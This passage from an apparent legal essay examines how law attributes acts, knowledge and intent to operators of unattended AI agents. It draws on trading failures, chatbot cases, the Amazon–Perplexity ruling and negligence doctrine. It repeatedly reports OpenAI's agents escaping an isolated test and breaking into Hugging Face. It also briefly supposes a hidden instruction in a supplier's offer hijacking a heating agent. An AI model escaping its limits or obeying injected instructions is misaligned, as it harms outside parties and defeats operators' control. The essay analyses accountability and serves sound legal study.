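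A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked. When trading opened, the switch activated the old function on the eighth server. Power Peg was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted completed trades and never retested the function, so it kept sending orders. While processing 212 customer orders, the system made over four million trades in 154 stocks and left Knight with unwanted positions worth more than $6 billion.

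Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error with Power Peg before the market opened. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Then employees trying to fix the problem removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function there too. Knight lost about $170,000 a second on average, so at that rate even an alert sent within five seconds would have come after a loss of about $850,000.

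The SEC found that Knight had no adequate control to compare its outgoing orders with what customers had ordered. Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account that collected the unwanted trades, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop new orders. It also had no written procedures requiring a second technician to check the installation, and no guidance for employees when a serious fault occurred. Its chief executive's annual certification was also defective. The case was the SEC's first under the rule, and Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

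The Knight case shows that making a firm legally responsible does not ensure that it is careful. Knight had a strong financial reason to avoid the failure, because it bore most of the loss, yet it left a limit disconnected. The rule did make the later inquiry much simpler, because the SEC only had to compare Knight's controls with those the rule required. It did not need to prove that anyone at the firm intended the trades, or decide whether the technician was more to blame than his managers.

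### Four conditions that agents may not meet

Both regimes regulate a bounded task, either driving on roads or sending trading orders. A general-purpose agent with access to email, payments and code has no such boundary, so a licence to "assist the business" would exclude almost nothing. A regulator could instead license particular powers. The housing company might be allowed to let software control the heating overnight but still need a person for contracts and new connections. This would work for the heating agent but would permit little of what a general-purpose agent is sold to do.

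Harm on the road and in the market is also fairly easy to measure. A regulator can check whether a car entered a closed lane or a trading position exceeded its limit. Driverless cars benefit from existing traffic rules, which legislators wrote for human drivers and the UK Act reuses for companies. A regulator could similarly count cold flats. But an agent that allocates flats or negotiates with suppliers would be hard to score for a licence, just as it would be for an audit.

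The third condition is a small number of operators. Driverless taxis are expensive enough to keep the number low, and financial regulators already license investment firms for other reasons. Agents are cheap, and almost any organisation can deploy one. To use invented figures, if a regulator spent five working days a year on each licence, 10,000 deployers would take 50,000 days, or the work of about 230 people, while 200 deployers would take five people. Licensing every deployer would probably lead to the kind of passive enforcement that New York City's hiring law has received.

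Finally, the regulator must be able to see the activity. Police officers can watch a car, and exchanges record the orders firms send them, so regulators don't have to rely on the company's account alone. But an agent acts mostly inside private systems. Even OpenAI and Hugging Face, both sophisticated technology companies, took nine days from the start of the break-in to connect it to OpenAI's agents. The tenant felt the cold but could not have known that the supplier's tool was involved. A licensing authority would therefore need a right to see the agent's action log, and preferably a second record from a source such as the heating system.

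With a narrow licence, the heating agent meets the first two conditions reasonably well. It meets the other two only if the law limits how many deployers need a licence and gives the regulator access to their records. A general-purpose office assistant meets hardly any of the four. For such agents, the American market access rule suggests instead putting duties on whoever controls a dangerous point of access. A bank could enforce spending limits on agents that make payments, and the maker of a building's control system could refuse unsafe commands, without either having to understand the agent.

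### The case for licensing large deployers

Even if most agents are unsuitable for licensing, a legislature could require a licence from organisations that deploy them above some threshold. The argument has four premises:

1. When nobody watches individual actions, the organisation that chose to run the system this way is best placed to limit it, monitor it and stop it.
2. The prospect of paying damages does not always make that organisation careful, because victims may be unable to prove what happened or the organisation may be unable to pay.
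3. A regulator that can withdraw permission can demand safeguards before anyone is hurt.
4. Above some level of potential harm, the benefit of these safeguards exceeds the cost of the licence.

The first premise is strong for the housing company, which wrote the instructions and could have kept a person on call. It is weaker if the provider controls the updates and the deployer cannot inspect them, which is a reason to place duties on both, as the UK Act does. Knight supports the second premise, because the firm left its limit disconnected even though it risked ruin. Cruise supports the third only in part, because the DMV did not use its strongest power until after the injury. The fourth premise depends on where the threshold is set.

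A good test for which deployers need a licence would combine how long the agent runs without review, whether its powers affect health, homes or income, and how many people it could harm at once. For example, a licence might be compulsory for any organisation whose agents control heating, water or medical equipment for more than 1,000 people without approval of each change. The computing power used to train a model, which California's frontier law relies on, would be a poor threshold for deployers, because a very large model may only summarise meetings while a small one can turn off the heating in 2,000 flats.

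### Cost, scope and concentration

Licensing has fixed costs that burden small organisations most. If compliance cost £50,000 a year, a landlord with 2,000 flats would pay £25 per flat, while one with 50 flats would pay £1,000. A size threshold could exempt the small landlord, but a burst pipe would injure its tenants just as badly. Adding conditions to permissions that organisations already need is cheaper for both. For instance, many social landlords in England are registered with a housing regulator, which could ask how they control their heating overnight. That regulator may know little about software, but it probably understands the risks of unheated flats better than a new AI authority would.

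The objection about scope is harder to meet. Any numerical threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it, for instance by dividing 2,000 flats among three subsidiaries. The law could count companies under common control as one, much as the European Commission's draft guidelines do with linked AI systems. An organisation may also cross the threshold without noticing, for example when an agent that began by booking plumbers gains access to the boilers a year later. Regulators could make the duty start when someone grants the new access, which companies can at least record. Any threshold will either miss some dangerous uses or catch many harmless ones.

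Licensing can also concentrate a market. Large companies can spread the cost over more customers, and they usually have more influence over the rules. The Los Angeles Times describes Waymo as the virtually undisputed leader among robotaxi companies, although the cost of the technology probably explains this better than the permits do. Small landlords might respond to a licensing law by handing their heating to a few licensed operators. Those operators could afford engineers and night staff, but one faulty update would reach far more homes than a single landlord's mistake.

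A dominant operator is also harder to suspend. When Cruise lost its permits, San Francisco's residents could take a bus or another taxi. If one company heated 200,000 flats, a regulator would hesitate to shut down its agents in January, and the company would know that. Operators would need a thermostat fallback, just as a system whose certificate can lapse would. Before licensing an operator, the regulator could require it to prove in a live test that it can switch every building to thermostats within minutes.

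## When a system's act, knowledge or intent counts as its operator's

A licence names the responsible organisation in advance, but the housing company needed no licence to run its agent, so a court would have to connect the night's events to the company afterwards. Lawyers call this attribution, which means assigning an act, a state of mind or a loss to a person or organisation.

Acts and states of mind need separate treatment, because a company can be responsible for an act that nobody there knew about or wanted. The housing company has a contract with the supplier only if its agent's acceptance counts as the company's own act. If the agent had accepted a price that was obviously a typing error, the supplier might try to cancel the contract, and the court would have to decide what the housing company knew. If the agent had broken into the supplier's network, a prosecutor would usually have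 to prove intent. Courts and legislatures have settled many of the questions about acts, fewer about knowledge and very few about intent.

### Contracts between two programs

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999 that nearly every US state has adopted, covers contracts that software makes. It defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages without review by an individual. Under section 14, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract even if no individual knew of the agents' actions or saw the terms. The drafters' commentary explains that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. The drafters foresaw programs that learn from experience and left courts free to interpret the definition accordingly.

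In a state that has adopted UETA, the supplier could therefore have a binding contract even though the manager was asleep. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that if a company's agent clicks "I agree", the company has probably agreed. Section 14 leaves the terms to ordinary contract law, so the housing company could still argue fraud or mistake. But the section has no special rule for an agent that does something its user could not have predicted.

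The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) supplied one in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting. The parties can agree how to attribute an automated system's actions, and if they have not, each action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. But the other party may not rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known this. If the heating agent had agreed to buy fuel at 50 times the market price, the supplier could probably not hold the housing company to the deal. A landlord might well want a control tool that promises lower fuel bills, so the company would probably remain bound by the actual contract. The Model Law binds nobody until a legislature enacts it, and it would not help the tenant, because its attribution rules concern the parties to the contract.

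### Disowning a chatbot

Companies have also tried to avoid responsibility for what their software tells customers. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket immediately and claim the discount within 90 days. According to another page of the website, the airline did not give this discount after travel. When Moffatt brought a claim, Air Canada argued it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

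In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline denied liability for what its chatbot had told a customer. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It attributed the chatbot's words to the airline, then separately found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make them accurate. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision concerned a small refund dispute and does not bind other courts, but on the same reasoning a company would probably struggle to disown a contract that its AI agent signed.

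### Why an AI agent is not a legal agent

In agency law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on behalf of someone else, the principal, and under the principal's control. Software cannot consent to such a relationship, owe loyalty or pay damages. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. Dickinson Wright points out that this puts companies at a disadvantage. An employer can sometimes avoid liability for an employee who was pursuing his own purposes (a "frolic"), but a company cannot use that defense for a tool.

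Courts and scholars borrow agency rules anyway, because a tool that chooses suppliers, unlike a hammer, raises the question of how far its authority extends. Actual authority comes from the principal's permission. Apparent authority arises when the principal's conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that permission exists. If the manager had told the heating agent not to sign with new suppliers, the agent would have had no actual authority to accept the offer. But if the company had connected the agent to the purchasing mailbox and let it sign repair contracts for months, the supplier might reasonably have believed that it could sign this one too. The company would have been safer if it had published a notice that only people can approve new suppliers.

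Sometimes the legal agent is the company behind the software. In *Mobley v Workday*, a federal court in California let a job applicant argue that Workday, which sells AI screening tools, had acted as the agent of the employers that used them. A company can be an agent in the ordinary legal sense, so the applicant did not have to claim that the software was one.

### Decisions that no official made

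In government, the dispute can be over whether a decision was made. In 2014, the Australian Taxation Office sent a taxpayer named Pintarich a letter with a payout figure of about A$839,000, described as including an estimated interest charge. An official had typed some details into a template, and a computer had produced the letter without his seeing it. Pintarich paid the sum, and the tax office later demanded more interest.

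In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges held that the tax office had never decided to waive the interest. They reasoned that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act expressing it, and that the official had not gone through that process. Justice Kerr dissented because he thought decisions without human mental processes were rapidly becoming normal. On the majority's approach, if a public authority's agent allocated a family a flat and the authority later reversed the allocation, the family might have no decision to rely on, and a family the agent rejected might have no decision to appeal.

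Legislatures can solve this problem by treating the computer's decision as an official's, without pretending that the official considered the case. Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act lets the head of the responsible department arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and treats those decisions as the department head's own. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make certain benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation.

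Attributing a decision to an official does not make it lawful. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government took welfare recipients' annual income from tax records and averaged it over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and claimed benefits in the second half would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. The government unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people before it abandoned the method in 2019. Blycha and colleagues cite the royal commission's 2023 report on the scheme as documenting automated decisions that caused harm at scale without adequate legal control. People had chosen the averaging method, but often nobody had properly examined the recipient's own case.

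### What a trading program's owner knew

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered what a company knows when its software makes a contract. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded through its own program. On 19 April 2017, an oversight at Quoine cut off the exchange's supply of outside prices, and its market for ether and bitcoin ran short of orders. Quoine's system then treated some customers as lacking enough collateral and began closing their positions at whatever price was available.

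B2C2's programmer had set an emergency price of about 10 bitcoin per ether in case the market ran short of orders. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for roughly 3,092 bitcoin. At the going rate of about 0.04 bitcoin per ether, it would have received about 12. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that its customers had traded by mistake, because nobody would knowingly pay 250 times the market price. The majority of the court rejected this defence in four steps:

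1. A mistake by one side undoes a contract only if the other side knew of the mistake or, under a more flexible rule, should have known and behaved unfairly.
2. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so it did only what its programmer had told it to do.
3. The relevant knowledge is therefore the programmer's, from the time he wrote the program until the trades.
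4. The programmer had not set the emergency price in the belief that only a mistaken trader would accept it, or in order to exploit such a trader.

Jonathan Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. He thought such a trader would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong, so B2C2 should not have kept the windfall just because no person was watching.

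The majority's test works much less well for an AI agent. Suppose a seller misplaces a decimal point and lists £120 valves at £1.20, and the heating agent orders 100 of them at night. The model company trained the model, the software firm wrote the agent's code, and the manager wrote a sentence telling it to buy cheaply. None of them wrote a rule about valves at £1.20, and only the manager works for the housing company. The second step of the reasoning is also doubtful, because a language model may respond differently to the same message. The trial judge in *Quoine* had suggested that the law might need to develop for artificial intelligence with something like a mind of its own.

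A court could treat the manager's instruction as the program and look at what he knew when he wrote it. He would almost never have known anything about a particular deal, so a company could avoid being found to have known of an error by leaving its agent unsupervised. Mance's test removes that advantage and lets a court make better use of the log. If the log showed the usual price of £120 next to the offer of £1.20, an honest buyer with that information would have spotted the error. The drawback is that judges might reopen deals because they think a hypothetical observer would have noticed something. That is a serious worry when a price is 10% too low, but hardly when it is wrong by a factor of 100.

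### Standards for agents without intentions

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, propose a broader use of objective tests in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Many legal rules depend on what someone intended.
2. AI agents have no intentions.
3. If those rules applied unchanged, people and companies could escape them by using an AI agent in place of a human one.
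4. The law should therefore judge what AI agents do by objective standards and hold the people and companies behind them responsible.

Under an objective standard, a court can either ask whether the conduct met a required level of care, as in negligence cases, or treat the agent as if it intended the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its actions. The third premise is the most persuasive. If a letting clerk knowingly tells an applicant that a damp flat has no damp, the applicant may have a claim for fraud. If an AI agent with access to the flat's damp report makes the same statement, there may be no person who lied, even though the applicant has signed the same lease. Philosophers may dispute the second premise, but the proposal depends little on it, because courts can apply an objective standard whether or not agents have intentions.

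In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) reach a similar result by a different argument. They argue that legal intent has never simply described a person's mental state, since courts infer it from conduct and impute it to companies, which have no minds. In their view, an AI system can therefore act intentionally for a particular legal purpose without being conscious and without becoming a legal person, which is a separate question. The paper puts it this way: "The AI is the means of attribution, not its target" (quoted in a summary by the law firm Jones Walker on Mondaq).

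Gervais and Nay propose five factors for deciding when to treat a system's conduct as intentional: autonomy and initiative, goal persistence, inducement of reliance, opacity, and deployment context. According to the summary on Mondaq, these are not elements of any recognised legal test.

### Whether OpenAI hacked Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test that was supposed to keep them isolated. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information by doing so. A related offence covers reckless damage, but it also requires the access to be intentional.

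Attributing the act to OpenAI seems fairly easy. OpenAI ran the agents for its own purposes, and no customer had given them a task. If an airline is responsible for its chatbot's answers, a company should presumably be responsible for what its agents did in its own experiment.

Intent is much harder to establish. Nothing in the published reports suggests that an employee wanted the agents to attack an outside company. Some employees knew about warning signs, and American courts have occasionally combined what different employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court upheld a bank's conviction after the trial judge told jurors to treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of its employees' knowledge. But even if their knowledge is combined, knowing that agents had misused an internal package store is far from intending to enter Hugging Face's systems.

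Under Ayres and Balkin's approach, the question would be whether a break-in was a foreseeable result of running the agents. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, three days after responders found that agents had gained administrator access to the package store. A jury could reasonably conclude that agents built to exploit security flaws might next attack something outside. However, a court cannot read "intentionally" in a criminal statute to mean "foreseeably". The proposal is therefore more useful to legislators, and to courts hearing negligence claims, than to a prosecutor using the current CFAA.

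The table applies Gervais and Nay's factors to the intrusion.

| Factor | What it measures | The Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and initiative | The gap between what people directed and what the system did | Wide, because the agents left an isolated test and attacked an outside company |
| Goal persistence | Whether the system kept going despite obstacles | Strong, because the agents found credentials and worked on the break-in for days |
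| Inducement of reliance | Whether the design encouraged trust or emotional engagement | Little or none |
| Opacity | Whether anyone can explain or reconstruct the behaviour | Mixed, because investigators recovered most of the message board activity but revised their view of the motive |
| Deployment context | Whether the setting was high-risk or the users vulnerable | High-risk, because OpenAI was testing hacking ability with some safeguards off |

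Three of the five factors clearly favour treating the agents' conduct as intentional. But the first factor creates a difficulty, because the further the agents' actions depart from OpenAI's instructions, the stranger it seems to call the resulting intention OpenAI's. The best answer comes from the law on corporate crime. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a purchasing agent at one of the company's hotels threatened a supplier as part of a boycott, although his superiors had told him not to take part. An appeals court upheld the company's conviction, so a company can acquire criminal intent from someone who disobeyed it. But the purchasing agent was a human who could commit the offence himself, and applying the rule to software would be a large step for a court to take without Congress.

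Dickinson Wright reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a non-profit, has sued OpenAI under California's computer access law. That law covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone or something to access it. The word "causes" helps the claimant establish the act, but the claimant still has to show knowledge. Another California law, AB 316, stops defendants in civil cases from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. Claimants must still prove any state of mind their claim requires, and according to the Mondaq summary, the law still allows evidence about causation and foreseeability.

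### Amazon against Perplexity

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, decided a case about AI agents and the CFAA on 4 August 2026. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an AI agent called the Assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the Amazon store, but the Assistant kept entering users' accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent. In March, a district court ordered Perplexity to stop, and Perplexity appealed.

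The result depended on how the Assistant works. It takes screenshots of the page on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), Judge Milan Smith reasoned for the court that "whoever" in the CFAA refers to a person or company, so the Assistant cannot itself access anything under the statute. Access means entering a computer system, and the user, not Perplexity, had entered Amazon's, using the Assistant as a tool.

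The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. It feared that Amazon's interpretation could turn ordinary shoppers into accomplices to a federal crime. It therefore lifted the order against Perplexity. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the ruling as better than the one it replaced. Eric Goldman, commenting in the same post, warns that a software provider may become the legally relevant actor if it crosses a line that is not yet clear.

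The ruling does not settle the Hugging Face case, for three reasons. First, Amazon's customers chose the tasks and used their own accounts, whereas OpenAI's agents had no outside user. If whoever uses the tool is the one who gains access, then OpenAI gained access, so the ruling may even strengthen the case for attributing the act to it. Second, Smith left open whether a company might gain access itself by exercising more control over its agent. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reads the opinion as leaving room for liability where an agent has greater autonomy or communicates more directly with the target's servers. Third, the court never had to decide what counts as intent. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that filed a brief in the case, says on its website that questions of AI "intent" are irrelevant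 to the outcome.

The ruling is also provisional. It concerned a temporary order on a limited record, and the court expressly left aside tort claims and Amazon's power to regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). Amazon then amended its claim. At a hearing on 20 November, the district judge indicated that at least one part might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). That part concerns the actions of Perplexity's own employees, which are still easier to fit into the statute than those of its agent.

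### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Two US senators want to change the statute instead. Josh Hawley, a Republican, argued at a subcommittee hearing on 30 September 2026 that AI agents are products and that their makers should be held responsible for reckless design. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that hacking laws could fall short because they require proof of intent, a standard written for humans (Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). He saw more promise in consumer protection and tort law, whose rules courts can adapt to new situations. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm also suggested letting consumers sue developers and deployers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) when an agent commits a cyberattack. Other Republicans on the subcommittee were more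 worried about falling behind China, and Krishnan reports that the hearing ended without agreement on next steps.

The next day, Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. MeriTalk describes separate rules for operators and developers:

- An operator would be liable under parts of the CFAA for knowingly running an AI agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss.
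- A developer would be criminally and civilly liable for failing to implement reasonable safeguards against hacking when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent was capable of hacking.

The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could also sue to block operators and developers that commit, attempt or conspire to commit a hacking offence.

As summarized here, the operator rule leaves it unclear who has to be reckless. Read literally, it requires the agent to be reckless, which is puzzling if agents have no states of mind. A court would then need something like Ayres and Balkin's objective standard to apply the rule. Hawley's own description, quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, is clearer, because it makes users liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". The developer rule also differs from Hawley's description. He spoke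 of prosecuting companies that know what their agents can do, but the words "had reason to know" would also cover a company that should have known and did not.

Reports differ on whether the bill has been introduced. Graham (2026) wrote in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* on 1 October that the senators had introduced it, while LaCasse wrote a day later that they had announced plans to do so. It was still a proposal when Dickinson Wright discussed it on 9 November. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to start again. A separate bill with a similar name, Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, has been before the Senate since July, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

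### Punishing someone for what an agent did

A criminal conviction accuses the defendant of wrongdoing in a way that an order to pay damages need not. Critics of the bill could therefore argue:

1. Punishment is just only if the defendant is at fault.
2. Fault depends on the defendant's own conduct and state of mind.
3. The operator of an unattended agent may neither intend nor know about its hacking.
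4. Convicting the operator would therefore punish someone without fault.

American courts take the first two premises seriously. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a man who had taken old bomb casings from an Air Force range and sold them as scrap, believing the Air Force had abandoned them. The statute did not mention criminal intent, but the Court held that the government still had to prove it.

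Even if the third premise is true, the conclusion may not follow, because the operator may have been at fault earlier. Under the usual American definition, a person is reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A driver who races through a town at night is reckless even if he does not want to hit anyone and does not see the pedestrian. Similarly, an operator that learns its agents have escaped their limits and restarts them without fixing the problem has itself made a blameworthy choice. This justifies the operator offence if the offence requires the operator itself to be reckless. It does not justify convicting a developer that merely "had reason to know" of a danger, since that developer may never have thought about the risk. Congress could keep the "reason to know" standard for civil claims and require actual knowledge for crimes.

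Corporate liability offers another reply, because courts already convict organisations, which have no minds. Under Britain's Bribery Act 2010, a company commits an offence if someone associated with it pays a bribe for its benefit, unless it proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. The company's fault is failing to take precautions. A similar offence for hacking by AI agents would not require a court to find intention in software, and a company with good controls and records would have a defence. A fine on this basis seems compatible with the first two premises and resembles the penalties that regulators already impose on trading firms with defective controls.

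The objection is strongest against sending individuals to prison. Murphy wants the heads of AI companies to "develop responsibly or face prison time". American law sometimes punishes executives for what happens under their authority. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rodents in a warehouse, although he had delegated the cleaning to others. But his fine was $250, and a prison sentence should require proof of what the executive personally knew. Such proof could be difficult to obtain in a case like the Hugging Face intrusion, where, according to OpenAI, the employees who saw the early warnings were not the executives Murphy wants to hold responsible.

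## Who pays when an unattended system causes harm

A tenant injured by an unattended system needs damages to cover her medical bills, and a defendant who is legally required to pay those damages. Sending an executive to prison would not cover her bills. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can fairly be held responsible for a machine that nobody controlled.

### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is the claimed situation in which a system causes harm and no one can fairly bear responsibility for it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the classic argument, which has four steps:

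1. It is just to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose between alternatives.
2. A machine that learns in use develops behaviour that its manufacturer cannot predict. Its operator often cannot supervise it either, because it is too fast or has better information.
3. Nobody else controls the machine.
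4. Therefore it is unjust to hold anyone responsible for what it does.

In one of his examples, a lift in an office tower learns from the building's traffic and changes the settings it had when the manufacturer installed it. It then leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. In another, a robot pet learns that galloping saves battery power and runs into a small child.

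The first premise is convincing about blame, but it doesn't specify what a person must have controlled. Although nobody controlled the robot's gallop, the manufacturer chose to let the robot change its gait without a speed limit, and the parents chose to run it near a child. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without properly advertising their dangers, but sets this aside as a different point. It would probably be the main point in a lawsuit.

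The second premise sets a higher standard of foresight than responsibility usually requires. Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge because, even if 97% of lifts run close to their best performance, any given lift may not. But people routinely take precautions against events they can predict only as a rate. A software firm that knows a block will be left freezing one night in 1,000 has a reason to set a minimum temperature, even if it cannot say which night or which block. The heating agent may not have learned anything on the night of the accident. Its behaviour was hard to predict mainly because a stranger made it an offer.

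The third premise is false in the heating case, where several organisations each controlled part of what happened. But the conclusion may still hold when an accident happens even though everyone took reasonable care. Matthias compares such cases to a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by radio, with a 20-minute delay, and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody blames the technician, and society bears the loss. This gap in blame seems real, but much narrower than the argument implies.

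### Blame and compensation

Matthias claims too much by mostly treating moral and legal responsibility together. Blame is a judgement on someone's conduct, while compensation settles who bears a loss that has already happened, and the law has long required some people to pay for harm they could not have prevented. A court may make the software firm pay without blaming it, on the ground that a business which profits from a risk should bear the cost when the risk materialises.

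The tenant might obtain compensation through negligence, the rules on employers and employees, product liability, or strict liability for dangerous things. The money would pay the hospital, but she may also want an explanation or an apology, and a payment without any finding of fault gives her neither.

### Negligence and the price of an alarm

To win a negligence claim, the tenant has to show that the housing company owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused a foreseeable kind of injury. The duty is easy to show, since a landlord that controls its tenants' heating plainly owes them some care.

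Foreseeability is also easier to prove than it sounds, because the company need not have foreseen the exact sequence of events. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy took a lamp inside, and it caused an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords held that he could recover damages because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even if an explosion was not. By the same reasoning, the housing company could have foreseen that software in charge of the heating might leave a block too cold in January, even if nobody imagined a supplier's agent with a control tool.

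Whether the company took reasonable care depends largely on what precautions would have cost. American judges often use a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case that also concerned unattended operation. A barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the employee in charge of it was ashore, where he had been for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the loss *L*:

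*B* < *P* × *L*

The court held that the owner should have had someone on board during the working hours of daylight. Suppose an alarm for cold blocks costs €8,000, and without it there is a 1% chance each year of a €2 million loss. The expected loss is €20,000 a year, so a company that saves the €8,000 is negligent, even if the alarm lasts only one year. This assumes that the alarm always works. If it prevents only a share *e* of the expected loss, the comparison becomes

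€8,000 < *e* × €20,000

and the law requires the alarm only if it prevents more than 40% of the loss. The same formula excuses the company from having 13 people review every action at night. At €40,000 each, they would cost at least €520,000 a year to prevent an expected loss of €20,000.

Nanda Min Htin argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that the formula fails for AI because nobody can determine *B*, the burden of taking precautions. If a hospital uses software to find tumours that doctors cannot see, a doctor who has to verify each result faces an almost infinite burden. The argument holds for verification, but some other precautions, such as a thermostat or an alarm, have a price that can be used for *B*.

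The probability is often harder to establish than the burden. If the housing company persuades the court that the yearly chance of an accident was 0.1%, the expected loss falls to €2,000 and the alarm was unnecessary. Few landlords have run agents long enough to know the true figure. Htin warns that courts may, in hindsight, treat the accident as proof of carelessness, and proposes a central database of AI failures that everyone could use to estimate the risk.

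The tenant must also prove that the missing precaution would have helped. An alarm that sounded 30 minutes after the temperature change and brought a caretaker 20 minutes later would have been too late if the pipe burst after 40 minutes. If an employee had turned down the heat, the tenant's lawyer could have questioned him about what he saw and when. Because the system ran unattended, her only evidence is the log, which her opponent holds.

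### What California's AB 316 leaves to prove

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 2026, prevents defendants who developed, modified or used the AI from using Matthias's conclusion to blame the software alone. In the heating case, this covers the model company, the software firm and the housing company.

The law firm Baker Botts fairly calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". AB 316 does not create a new claim or a presumption of fault. In California the tenant would still have to prove that the housing company was careless and that this caused the harm. The company could still present evidence that the harm was unforeseeable or that another company was more to blame.

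The California Legislature abolished the defence that an AI agent acted by itself, but a defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable because no careful landlord could have expected an agent to do this. The two defences are similar, and courts could distinguish them by admitting evidence only about what people knew or could have done. The agent's independence would then excuse nobody, though it might help explain why nobody thought of a particular precaution.

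The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have eased the burden of proof for people harmed by AI systems. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Under certain conditions, they would have presumed that a defendant's fault caused what the AI system did or failed to do. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement on it. People in the EU who sue for negligence over harm caused by an AI system therefore still depend on ordinary national rules of evidence.

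### The agent as an employee

In many countries, if a caretaker had carelessly turned down the heating, the housing company would have to pay for his mistake, however well it had trained him. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. The claimant normally has to show that the person who made the mistake was an employee or in a similar position, that he committed a wrong, and that the wrong was closely connected to his job.

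The heating agent meets the first and last conditions by analogy, since it did the company's work under the company's instructions. It is harder to show that the agent committed a wrong, because negligence requires a duty of care, which an employee can owe but software cannot. A court would have to ask whether a human who did the same things would have been negligent.

In 2019, an expert group advising the European Commission proposed that an organisation using autonomous technology in place of a human helper should be liable as it would have been for the human. Once machines perform better than people, the group would judge them against other available machines. This would help the tenant because she would not have to show which precautions her landlord should have taken. She would only have to show that a careful purchasing clerk would not have given a stranger control of the boilers without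 asking anyone, and the log might be enough to prove that.

Treating the agent as an employee could let a company argue that the agent was not acting for it when the harm occurred. This "frolic" defence is not available for a mere tool. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not liable for an employee who leaked colleagues' payroll data out of a grudge. The housing company might make a similar argument if a hidden instruction in the supplier's offer had taken control of its heating agent. That argument seems weak, because the company had exposed the agent to strangers' messages.

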